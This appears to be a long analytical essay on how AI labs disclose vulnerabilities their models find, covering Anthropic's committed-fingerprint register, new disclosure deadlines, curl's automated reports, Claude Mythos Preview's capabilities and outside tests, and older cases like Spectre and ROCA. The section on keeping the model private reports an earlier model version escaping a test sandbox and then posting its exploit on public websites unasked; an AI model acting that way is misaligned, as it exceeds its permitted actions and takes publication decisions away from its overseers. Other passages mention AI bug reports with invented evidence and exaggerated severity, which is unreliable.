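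Anthropic doesn't list a random number among the things it hashes. It lists a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw, which nobody is likely to guess word for word. But Anthropic leaves unknown fields empty, so a sparse entry would be easier to guess. Each finding also has an eight-character code, but a computer making a billion guesses a second could try every possible code in under an hour. Adding a random number would take almost no effort and would make even sparse entries too hard to guess.

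Anthropic hashes each document as a whole, so readers need the full text to check its fingerprint. Anthropic therefore can't prove what it committed to without also publishing the steps to reproduce the flaw. If it hashed each field separately, with a different random number for each, it could reveal the project and severity first and the steps later. It already does something similar with the proof of concept, since the document contains only that file's fingerprint.

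There are other things that no commitment can prove:

- **Truth and severity.** An imaginary flaw has a fingerprint too. The hashed text includes the severity ratings, so readers can check that Anthropic hasn't altered them since, but not that they were right.
- **Completeness.** A lab can leave findings out. It could also commit to a great many and reveal only the impressive ones. Anthropic makes this harder by never removing a fingerprint, but if it withdraws a finding before publication, readers see only the fingerprint and the date.
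- **Timing.** The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the fingerprint. Outsiders can be sure only that the text existed by the time somebody saved a copy of the register.

Patrick Garrity of the security-data company VulnCheck audited the register after Anthropic updated it in late August. He counted 202 findings marked as fixed, while the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic waits between a patch and publication, which may explain part of the difference. He also counted 245 withdrawn entries, more than were marked as fixed. In June, Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that something about the data was "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

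The register only partly answers that complaint, but it does make it harder for Anthropic to hide what it knew. If criminals attack a flaw that Anthropic had listed but not yet reported, the text Anthropic later reveals will show that it knew about the flaw before the attack. Anthropic therefore has a reason to keep its queue of unreported flaws short, as long as it actually reveals the text.

### The deadlines for 2027

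On 16 November 2026 Anthropic announced shorter deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The new deadlines apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports keep the old ones.

| | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
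| Publication, flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days |
| Contact with an outside coordinator if the maintainer is silent | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |

A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, or 7 more if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic may set a different date for unusually difficult repairs.

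Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw to Lantern's maintainer on 4 January 2027. If she hasn't replied by 19 January, Anthropic will try to bring in a coordinator. She replies, but the repair is difficult, and she asks for more time as the 3 February deadline approaches. Anthropic gives her until 17 February. She releases a fix on 12 February, and Anthropic publishes the full technical details on 14 March, 69 days after its report. If she had missed the extended deadline, Anthropic would have published without a fix.

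Under these rules, a day or two's difference in when a flaw is fixed can greatly change when its details become public. Without an extension, the full details of a flaw fixed on 2 February stay private until 4 March, while a flaw fixed on 4 February has already been public for a day when the patch arrives. Project Zero's fixed date avoids this problem. Anthropic also doesn't define how much it will reveal about a flaw that has no patch. It promises "details" at the deadline or after a patch, whichever comes first, and "full technical details" 30 days after a patch. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, called similar wording in the old policy contradictory. Anthropic most likely means that it will publish a short notice first and the rest later.

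Severity now matters more because it determines whether a maintainer gets 30 days or 45. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating in a dispute, so maintainers have a new reason to rate flaws as less serious. This incentive can't explain the gap that Garrity measured, because maintainers had 90 days for flaws of every severity at the time.

### Many flaws, few fixes

Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. Different models increasingly find the same flaws, so the company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. Models can also help write fixes, so repairs should take less time.

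The dnsmasq and PHP cases support the first reason, but Anthropic says only that rediscovery is rising. It gives no rate, though it could probably estimate one from its own records. Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's reports arrived.

The second reason fits companies better than volunteers. In May Anthropic said that business customers had used one of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 by then. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but this is weak evidence that 30 days is enough, because the average leaves out flaws that were still unpatched. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

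A short deadline could therefore expose many unfixed flaws. Between May and November, Anthropic sent about 255 reviewed reports a month. At that pace, if maintainers fix four out of five flaws in time, it will publish about 50 unfixed flaws a month. If the share fixed in time is closer to that for the May reports, the number will be well over 100. Project Zero published 95 unfixed flaws in its first eleven years.

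Anthropic may not publish all of the flaws. By June, Garrity had found ten that Anthropic hadn't published by the 90-day deadline, and 168 more were due to reach that deadline within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding overdue reports of high- and critical-severity flaws. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days and then plans to publish the reports on its dashboard. Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new 30-day one.

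Anthropic's leniency was kind to overworked volunteers, but it gave maintainers who saw it little reason to take the next deadline seriously. Project Zero gets prompt repairs partly because vendors know that it will publish. A strict deadline works on a company that is putting off a fix it could make, but it doesn't help a volunteer who is already working as fast as possible. Publishing the flaw at that point gives attackers details without bringing the fix closer.

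Three weeks before the announcement, Emily Fox of Red Hat argued for a process built on human trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), whose title is the same as hers in Spanish, makes the argument in more detail. Specialists still have to validate each finding, judge its real impact, develop a reliable fix and advise operators. For example, if Anthropic had reported the first PHP flaw under its new rules, the deadline with the standard extension would have been 24 September, almost four weeks before the fix. Anthropic could have used its exception for difficult repairs, but then the date would have depended on negotiation, as Fox would presumably prefer.

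### Forty-five findings in one email

The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed. Many of these will now come from OSS Scanner, a free service that sends a model's reports straight to projects that have signed up (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Zorz points out that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline these findings follow.

The exemption makes sense while nobody knows whether a finding is real, because a deadline would push maintainers to disprove false claims before Anthropic published them. That reason no longer applies once a maintainer has confirmed the flaw, so Anthropic could set a deadline then.

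The curl project joined OSS Scanner at the end of October. On 5 November its maintainers received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives their verdict:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not faults at all.
- 1 was backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

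Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, close to the 94.2% that the outside firms had judged real, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. That low figure doesn't apply to Anthropic's other reports, because people have searched curl's code for flaws for years, the model had rated nearly everything low, and the maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Still, the curl results show that a high rate of "real" findings can be a poor measure of security.

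Stenberg posted the reports publicly, under curl's new policy for minor flaws, and spread them over several days to avoid overloading his colleagues. By 18 November, they had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems, a much higher proportion than on Anthropic's dashboard, though most of the problems were trivial and had never affected a user. He is considering leaving the programme if the findings don't become more serious.

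Some of the reports came with a suggested patch. A few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. A patch also saves less time than it seems to, because most of the work is assessing the report. Stenberg said in his talk that the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the flaw. The backwards finding is a good reason not to skip the assessment.

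GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, has had similar trouble. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Michael Catanzaro (2026) says that most AI reports are now good, but they are long, exaggerate severity and sometimes contain invented evidence. Reviewing a proposed fix also adds work for people who already have too much. He still opposes banning AI-written reports, because attackers will scan the code if developers don't.

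### How fast to send reports

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) says that a team of seven assessed the three or four security reports curl received each week. By late October 2026, curl had received about ten on some days. The team had stopped accepting reports for all of July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says that no emergency came up and the maintainers recovered their enthusiasm, though he couldn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything. Valsorda first thought the pause went too far, but then found he had no argument for treating reports as the best use of a maintainer's time.

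Anthropic's new deadlines leave little room for a break like curl's. If Anthropic had sent curl a serious finding on 1 July under these rules, it would have turned to a coordinator on 16 July and published the finding on 31 July, three days before curl accepted reports again. Anthropic could have made an exception, but volunteers can't count on one when they plan a holiday.

Some overworked maintainers do not want longer embargoes. In April the security coordinator Jeremy Stanley wrote that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle quoted him in May and added that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several internet address servers seemed to agree. For them, a shorter deadline is less of a problem than the number of reports and the work of handling them in secret.

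Anthropic says that before it sends many findings to one project, it will agree on a sustainable pace with the maintainers, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. By May, some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Pacing matters because the deadline for each flaw starts when the flaw is reported, not when it is discovered.

A project might have 60 serious flaws and a maintainer who can fix five a month. If Anthropic reports them all at once, 55 are still open when the 30 days end, and it publishes them unfixed. If it reports five a month, it never has to publish an unfixed flaw, but the maintainer doesn't hear about the last five for eleven months. Users wait equally long for fixes either way. Pacing the reports only forces attackers to find the flaws themselves, which Anthropic says is becoming easier.

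Pacing reports is still better than publishing 55 unfixed flaws at once, provided the most dangerous ones are reported first. But the only limit on how long Anthropic may hold a finding is its promise to notify maintainers "as soon as possible". It could publish the average time between discovery and report alongside its other figures, so readers could tell how much of the delay was Anthropic's.

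## Claude Mythos Preview: reporting a capability while its findings are unpatched

On 7 April 2026, six weeks before it opened the dashboard, Anthropic published 15 fingerprints in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to convince people that the model was a large advance, but they couldn't show most of their evidence because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. The report explained three of the new flaws in full and gave much less detail about the rest.

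| What they published | What it covered |
|---|---|
| A full explanation | A 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash machines running OpenBSD, a 16-year-old memory error in the video library FFmpeg, and a 17-year-old flaw that gives an outsider full control of some FreeBSD servers |
| An exploit walkthrough | Two Linux exploits based on flaws that developers had patched more than a year earlier |
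| A type or consequence, with a fingerprint | Attacks on browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen, errors in cryptography libraries and several others |
| A count | "Thousands" of further flaws of high or critical severity |

The fingerprints cover 15 documents (seven reports and eight proofs of concept), at least two of which concern the same flaw, so they commit Anthropic to at most 14 flaws out of thousands. Carlini and colleagues promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They admitted that some of their claims were hard to verify.

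Anthropic's April count of severe flaws was a projection from a sample. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. If that rate held for the rest, Anthropic had over a thousand additional critical flaws. But in Garrity's later comparison, maintainers rated the findings much less severely than Claude did. Although the two samples differ, maintainers know how people use their software, so the April projection was probably too high.

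Carlini and colleagues were more open about method and cost. They gave each copy of the model one file to examine, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws, and had another copy discard trivial findings. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the total is a better guide to the cost of a search.

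Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had built two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a much longer safety document published the same day, adds that nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, and that the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains attacks. The count therefore shows how reliably the model can exploit a flaw rather than how many ways it found into Firefox. When the testers removed those two flaws, the model still did better than earlier models.

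Carlini and colleagues also reported that several thousand scans of the Linux kernel produced no working remote attack, because the kernel has several layers of defence. Operators can use such results to decide which protections to keep, and the only drawback for the lab is that publishing them makes its report less dramatic.

### Why Anthropic kept the model private

Anthropic says it chose the restriction largely because of the model's cyber abilities. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dangerous models, did not require it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks worried them most.

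The system card also describes an earlier version of the model disclosing an exploit without being asked. A tester had told it to escape from a sealed-off computer and message the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. Disclosure policies assume that a person decides what to publish, so a lab whose models search for flaws also has to control where those models can post.

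### Who could hear about the findings

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations. In its launch terms, Anthropic said partners would share information with each other as far as they could, and that it would report publicly within 90 days, which it did in its May update.

The terms also kept partners' findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, the partners had pushed for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. That fear was reasonable, but a partner that found a flaw in a widely used product could not freely warn the product's other users.

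In May 2026 Anthropic loosened the rule, so partners may now share findings, tools and code with regulators, maintainers, the press or anybody else if they follow the usual disclosure norms. Anthropic had begun telling partners about the change the week before Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the company that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks, so his letter can't have been the original cause.

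The new terms let partners share their findings but don't require them to. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* adds the critics' objection that 40 to 50 organisations still see the findings first. Anthropic later did more to address this by widening access to the models. In August it added the successor, Mythos 5, to its Claude Security product, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

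### What a capability report gives to whom

A lab can publish some parts of a capability report and withhold others, because they are useful to different people.

| Content | Policymakers | Defenders | Rival labs | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | A comparison between models | A rough warning | A target to beat | A guide to which model to use |
| Counts | A sense of scale | A forecast of how many patches to expect | Evidence that searching pays | The same evidence |
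| Flaw types | An idea of which systems are at risk | A list of things to check | Skills to train | Places to look |
| Worked examples | Something independent experts can check | Tests for their own tools and defences | Tests for their own models | Techniques to reuse |
| Discovery method | A clue to how soon others will manage it | A set-up to copy | A set-up to improve | A set-up to copy |
| Transcripts | Evidence of how much people helped the model | Lessons in using it well | Possible training material | Step-by-step lessons |

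People easily misread scores, even though these look like the safest thing to publish. Quartz and The Next Web reported that Mythos Preview could build working exploits for its newly found flaws on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases. The system card gives a score of 0.83 for CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. The reported figure probably came from there, which would mean that a result about known flaws had turned into a much more alarming one about unknown flaws. By then, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in bank chiefs to discuss the model's findings.

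The Linux walkthroughs are the most debatable part of the April report. Carlini and colleagues thought they added no risk, because the patches were more than a year old and the exploits needed a permission that is disabled on most well-protected machines. That is a good answer for those two flaws, but an attacker could still learn from the techniques. Anthropic could have shown the full walkthroughs privately to outside experts.

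### Whether it helps to know that something is possible

An announcement can help attackers even if it describes no techniques. Suppose a criminal group could spend $20,000 on a search that would bring in $100,000 if it worked. If the group thinks the chance of success is 5%, its expected return is $5,000, so it doesn't search. If a lab's announcement persuades the group that the chance is 50%, the expected return rises to $50,000 and it starts searching.

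In April, though, criminals could not use the model Anthropic had announced. Other statements in the report were more useful to them. Carlini and colleagues told companies without access to the model that they could probably find many hundreds of flaws with models already on sale. This was good advice, but it applied equally to attackers. They also revealed that they were reporting further flaws in FreeBSD and had a proof of concept for at least one. Chainguard says it later found a PHP flaw after learning little more than the product's name. FreeBSD is an entire operating system, so its name narrows a search less, but Anthropic could have omitted the name without weakening its case.

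Rival labs had the most to gain, since they could train their own models to do the same. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another large advance in cyber skills, the same month, so it can hardly have needed the idea from Anthropic.

Silence would not have worked for long either. About 50 organisations knew of the model, and their patches would have revealed its capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 large organisations published. The number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Attackers would have noticed the increase, while defenders outside the programme would have had no explanation for it and less reason to prepare. Announcing the capability was therefore probably right, though the report could have been vaguer about unpatched products.

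### An outside test of the model

Anthropic gave the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to the model, so AISI could test the capability directly. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. AISI also placed the model in a simulated company network where a complete takeover needs 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. It completed the takeover in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

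The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

The model did better in AISI's later tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it completed the takeover in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also finished a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it had previously failed to do. Epoch AI explains that some early tests used a weaker version than the one Glasswing partners received. Evaluators and their readers need to know which version is being tested.

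None of this verified the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported. AISI tested whether the model could attack networks that AISI had built for the purpose, and didn't review Anthropic's unpublished findings. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws, because Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free usage, and any model finds more flaws when people use it to search more. In curl, which people had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real.

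### Smaller models on the published flaws

The fully explained flaws let outsiders test whether finding them had required Mythos Preview. Stanislav Fort works at AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight smaller models the piece of code containing the FreeBSD flaw, with some background. All eight recognised the error, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the whole problem, while another described the code as robust.

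A reader, Chase Brower, then pointed out that the small model also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models three times on each version and published the results two days after his original article. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but also in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. Three of them, including the small one, reported a flaw every time. Their reasoning about the vulnerable code was often right, but a maintainer could not have used their verdicts to tell whether the code had been repaired.

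Fort had also told the models where to look, which is much of the work of finding a flaw. *Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, another security company, describes a harder test in which five models were each given the whole file containing each flaw eight times. Only one of the 40 attempts on the OpenBSD file named the right piece of code as the main problem and explained part of the cause. Two of the 40 attempts on the FreeBSD file did so.

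These results don't prove that the models could never have found the flaws. Eight attempts per model is very few, though it is hard to compare with Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD, which covered many files. The set-up also matters a great deal. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs of a test by the firm Vidoc, according to The Decoder. The same model failed all eight attempts in Semgrep's whole-file test.

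AISLE then built a simple scanner that searches code without being given the flaw's location. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with the small model. The scanner also found new flaws, which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. These are better evidence of its ability, because its developers already knew about the first flaw when they built it.

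Fort is probably right that many organisations can find serious flaws with cheap models and a well-designed system, but he didn't show that those models can build the exploits. None of his models found Mythos Preview's way around the main obstacle in the FreeBSD attack, and he didn't run the alternatives they suggested. Carlini and colleagues said that the exploits they could discuss were the simplest, so tests on the published flaws can't show how good Mythos Preview is at its best.

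### Checking evidence that has to stay secret

Anthropic, AISLE and Semgrep all had products to sell. Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their free credits ran out. It gave up the income from a general release, which suggests that it took the danger seriously, but withholding a model as too dangerous is also good publicity.

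AISLE argues for comparing companies by public advisories and the CVE credits that maintainers give to finders. Anyone can check those, but in April such a comparison would have missed the more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found that maintainers hadn't yet patched. Trail of Bits, the security firm that helps run OpenAI's Patch the Planet, offers another partial check. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* counts 64 proposed code changes and 51 reported issues from the first week, all public, while more serious findings stay private. As OpenAI's partner, the firm isn't neutral, but outsiders can judge the public changes for themselves.

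A random sample would be a better test of the private findings. The lab would first publish fingerprints of its entire list. An outside body would then choose 100 of them at random, and the lab would show it those reports and their transcripts in confidence. If 90 were real, the share for the whole list would probably be within about six percentage points of 90%. The lab could not pick its best examples, and the outside body could see from the transcripts how much the lab's staff had helped the model.

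Because the reviewers would learn of up to 100 unpatched flaws, they would have to be few and trustworthy. AISI has the skills, but it belongs to a government that might want to use the flaws. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with members from the public and private sectors could eventually take over work like Glasswing's. Such a body could also do these audits.

### GPT-2 and the missing patch

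Labs had withheld a model before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for deception and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. By then, two computer science graduates had published a copy of similar size. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi contrasts OpenAI's general caution about a model it didn't yet understand with Anthropic's specific fear of exploits for nearly all software. Anthropic had better evidence of danger and gave outsiders more ways to test it.

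In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that AI researchers should not simply copy the disclosure norms of computer security. Publication does more good than harm if attackers would have learned the information anyway or can't use it, or if defenders can turn it into an effective remedy. Software flaws usually meet the last condition, since one vendor can write a patch and send it to every user. No similar patch can protect people from convincing lies produced with AI. Openness may therefore be right for software flaws but not for AI research.

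Maintainers can repair each flaw Mythos Preview finds, and models can help them do it, so the harm is easier to prevent than the social harms Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind. But the capability itself has no maintainer to notify and no patch. The closest thing to an embargo is letting defenders use the model before attackers have anything similar.

The head start was short. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and can also remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, had cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 from February. AISI warned that this gap did not predict how soon open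 models would match Mythos Preview's jump.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gives the model's CyberGym score as 84.5%, slightly above the 83% that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview in April. Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks of testing with security partners, then released them. On this benchmark, the head start lasted less than five months.

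Anthropic's lead may have lasted longer on harder tasks. Epoch AI considers the CyberGym benchmark nearly saturated, meaning that strong models have similar scores near the top. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, but the public Fable 5 had filters that pass cyber tasks to a weaker model, so Z.ai may not have been comparing its model with Anthropic's best. GLM-5.3 scored below both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for building exploits.

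In late August, when GLM-5.3's weights became available, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws. Partners with large engineering teams had probably fixed many more in their own products, but most of the flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had announced in April were still unpatched. When so few flaws are fixed during a head start, a lab has another reason to start by reporting the ones that weaker models can also find.

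## Old RSA keys and faulty processors: flaws with no quick fix

Anthropic's head start was short even for flaws that a maintainer can patch. Some flaws can't be fully patched, and users are safe only once they replace a chip, an identity card or a whole type of encryption. A deadline of 30 or 90 days can't speed up those replacements much.

The best-known examples are Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces that another program can detect. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory, which may contain passwords. Spectre let one program make another leak its secrets. Software makers could block Meltdown, though this slowed computers down, but they had only partial defences against Spectre, and a proper repair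 required new processors.

### Seven months of secrecy

Jann Horn of Google Project Zero reported the processor flaws now called Meltdown and Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Project Zero's usual 90-day disclosure deadline would have fallen on 30 August, but the team made an exception, and the companies chose 9 January 2018 as the disclosure date. By then three teams had independently found Meltdown and two had found Spectre, in types of chips that had been on sale for about twenty years. Earlier published research had led all of the teams to investigate the same area.

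Intel told large customers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Lenovo and the Chinese company Alibaba about the flaws, but it did not tell the US government, whose computer emergency team learned of them from the news. Members of Congress wanted to know why. Smaller cloud hosts, which had heard nothing, began sharing information among themselves. Theo de Raadt, the founder of OpenBSD, complained that only the biggest companies had received a warning.

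The secret came out because Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing in a large fix that slowed every machine. The news site The Register reported on 2 January that Intel's processors had a serious flaw, and a researcher in Amsterdam showed that he had reproduced Meltdown. The companies published on 3 January, six days earlier than planned.

CERT/CC's first notice told users to replace their processors. That would have fully fixed the problem, but it was useless advice for anyone running a data centre, and CERT/CC soon told users to install updates instead. Some of those updates were faulty, and on 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing its first fix for Spectre because it made computers restart. So seven months had not been enough to prepare well, and 90 days would presumably have been worse. No large attack using either flaw is publicly known, perhaps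 because an attacker must first get a program running on the victim's machine and by then usually has easier options.

### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

A different flaw caused many secure chips made by the German company Infineon to create weak keys for RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing data. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can read the owner's messages or forge the owner's signature. Infineon's software chose the primes from too narrow a range, which made them much easier to recover. Researchers in the Czech Republic found the flaw, later named ROCA, in early 2017. They told Infineon in February and announced it publicly eight months later, on 16 October.

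Estonians use their identity cards to sign contracts and vote, and about 750,000 cards contained the chips, in a country of 1.3 million people. Estonia's authorities heard about the flaw only on 30 August. They told the public within a week and restricted access to the database of public keys, which an attacker would have needed. The cards could also use another kind of cryptography, so most holders could update them over the internet. On 3 November the government suspended the certificates of cards that people had not yet updated.

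Estonia had been issuing the flawed cards since October 2014. If it issued them at an even pace, it gave out well over 100,000 more after Infineon learned of the flaw and before Estonia did. An embargo on a hardware flaw does this extra harm because factories keep making products that somebody will have to replace.

In October the researchers published a warning and a tool that let anyone test a key, but they held back the method until a conference paper about two weeks later. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange worked out an attack from the announcement before the paper came out. They are among the best in the field, so this doesn't show that ordinary criminals could have done it. But the test necessarily revealed what was odd about the weak keys, and owners couldn't have found those keys without a test.

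### DeepMind's two papers on RSA-1024

RSA keys also weaken as computers and attack methods improve. A 1024-bit key, whose public number has 309 digits, is now too short to be secure. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two papers on attacking such keys with fewer resources. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) gives a detailed account in Russian.

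The first paper builds on an attack that other researchers demonstrated in September. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes that attack as practical against 1024-bit keys. The attacker gets a signing service to sign a huge number of chosen inputs, then uses the results to forge one more signature without ever learning the secret primes. DeepMind's two agents repeated the computation with the same key, writing about 33,500 lines of code and running 336 experiments without anyone having to debug by hand.

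| | September experiment | DeepMind's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing work for one forgery | 1,380 core-years | 391 core-years |
| Time taken | 5 months | 3.2 days |
| Signing device | A real one | A software imitation |

A core-year is one processor core working for a year. At an assumed two cents an hour per core, 391 of them cost about $70,000. The agents got most of the gain from better engineering, not new mathematics. The attack also needs about four billion signatures from the victim's service. A service that produced a thousand a second would need 46 days to supply them, so an operator who limits or notices the requests can stop the attack. The attack does not work in this form against a device that computes each message's fingerprint itself.

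The second paper concerns attackers who want to break many keys. *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) had already shown in theory that factoring keys together reduces the computation needed for each. DeepMind estimates that an attacker could do one large preparatory computation, about as much work as breaking a single key, and then break each 1024-bit key with a thirtieth of the usual work. Breaking one hundred keys this way would take about as much work as breaking four or five separately. The estimate comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has built the attack. Breaking a key on its own would still take between 500,000 and a million core-years.

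Antipov doesn't mention the researchers warning operators in advance or withholding any details. Doing neither seems defensible. NIST, the US standards institute, stopped allowing 1024-bit keys for new signatures years ago, though it still allows them for checking old ones. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Operators who still use the short keys have already ignored much advice, and learning what an attack would cost may persuade a few of them to switch. But the people at risk are often the operators' customers, who can't choose the keys.

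### Proving a result without revealing it

A researcher who withholds a method still has to convince people that it works, which is easy with factoring. In September 2026, someone named Lu published a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a challenge number with 260 digits. Lu gave very few details about how he found it, but as Scientific American points out, anyone can confirm the result by division. Similarly, a lab that could break a real system could prove it by signing a message with a challenge key that outsiders had created for the purpose.

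This doesn't work for an attack that nobody can run yet. Google Quantum AI had this problem in 2026, when it published a new estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many websites and Bitcoin. Google had designed a more efficient circuit, or sequence of operations, for part of the attack, but did not want to publish it. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

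To illustrate the basic idea, suppose Anna says she knows the combination to a safe. Ben writes a random word on a slip of paper and drops it through a slot in the safe. He turns away while Anna opens the door and reads him the word. Ben is now convinced that she can open the safe, but he has learned nothing about the combination.

Google's proof does the same for a circuit, roughly as follows:

1. Google computes a fingerprint of the secret circuit and publishes it, which fixes the circuit from then on.
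2. A public program counts the circuit's operations and the quantum bits it uses, then tests its arithmetic on many inputs. An ordinary computer can do this.
3. The fingerprint determines the test inputs, so Google can't pick the ones that happen to work.
4. Google runs the program on the secret circuit and produces a short mathematical proof that the program ran correctly and the circuit passed.
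5. Anyone can check that proof without seeing the circuit.

A reader can then be confident that Google has a circuit of the stated size that almost always gives the right answer. If the circuit failed on 1% of inputs, it would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing a thousand random tests. But the proof covers only the circuit, not the estimate of how large and reliable a real machine must be. That estimate rests on engineering assumptions, which readers have to judge. A mistake in the public program could also allow a false claim to pass.

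Rivals can learn from the proof how well the circuit performs, though not how it is designed, and that gives them a target. Sreeram Kannan, the founder of EigenCloud, claimed that two students with AI agents reached about 80% of Google's unpublished result in a weekend, according to Coinlive. Kannan was promoting a public contest to improve such circuits, so he had a reason to make it sound easy. If he is even roughly right, withholding the circuit delayed rivals only briefly.

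### The weaknesses that the labs will not describe

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed a more serious finding. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs had told the US government and consulted it on what to reveal. They did not name the affected methods and are withholding their techniques and the exact dates of discovery.

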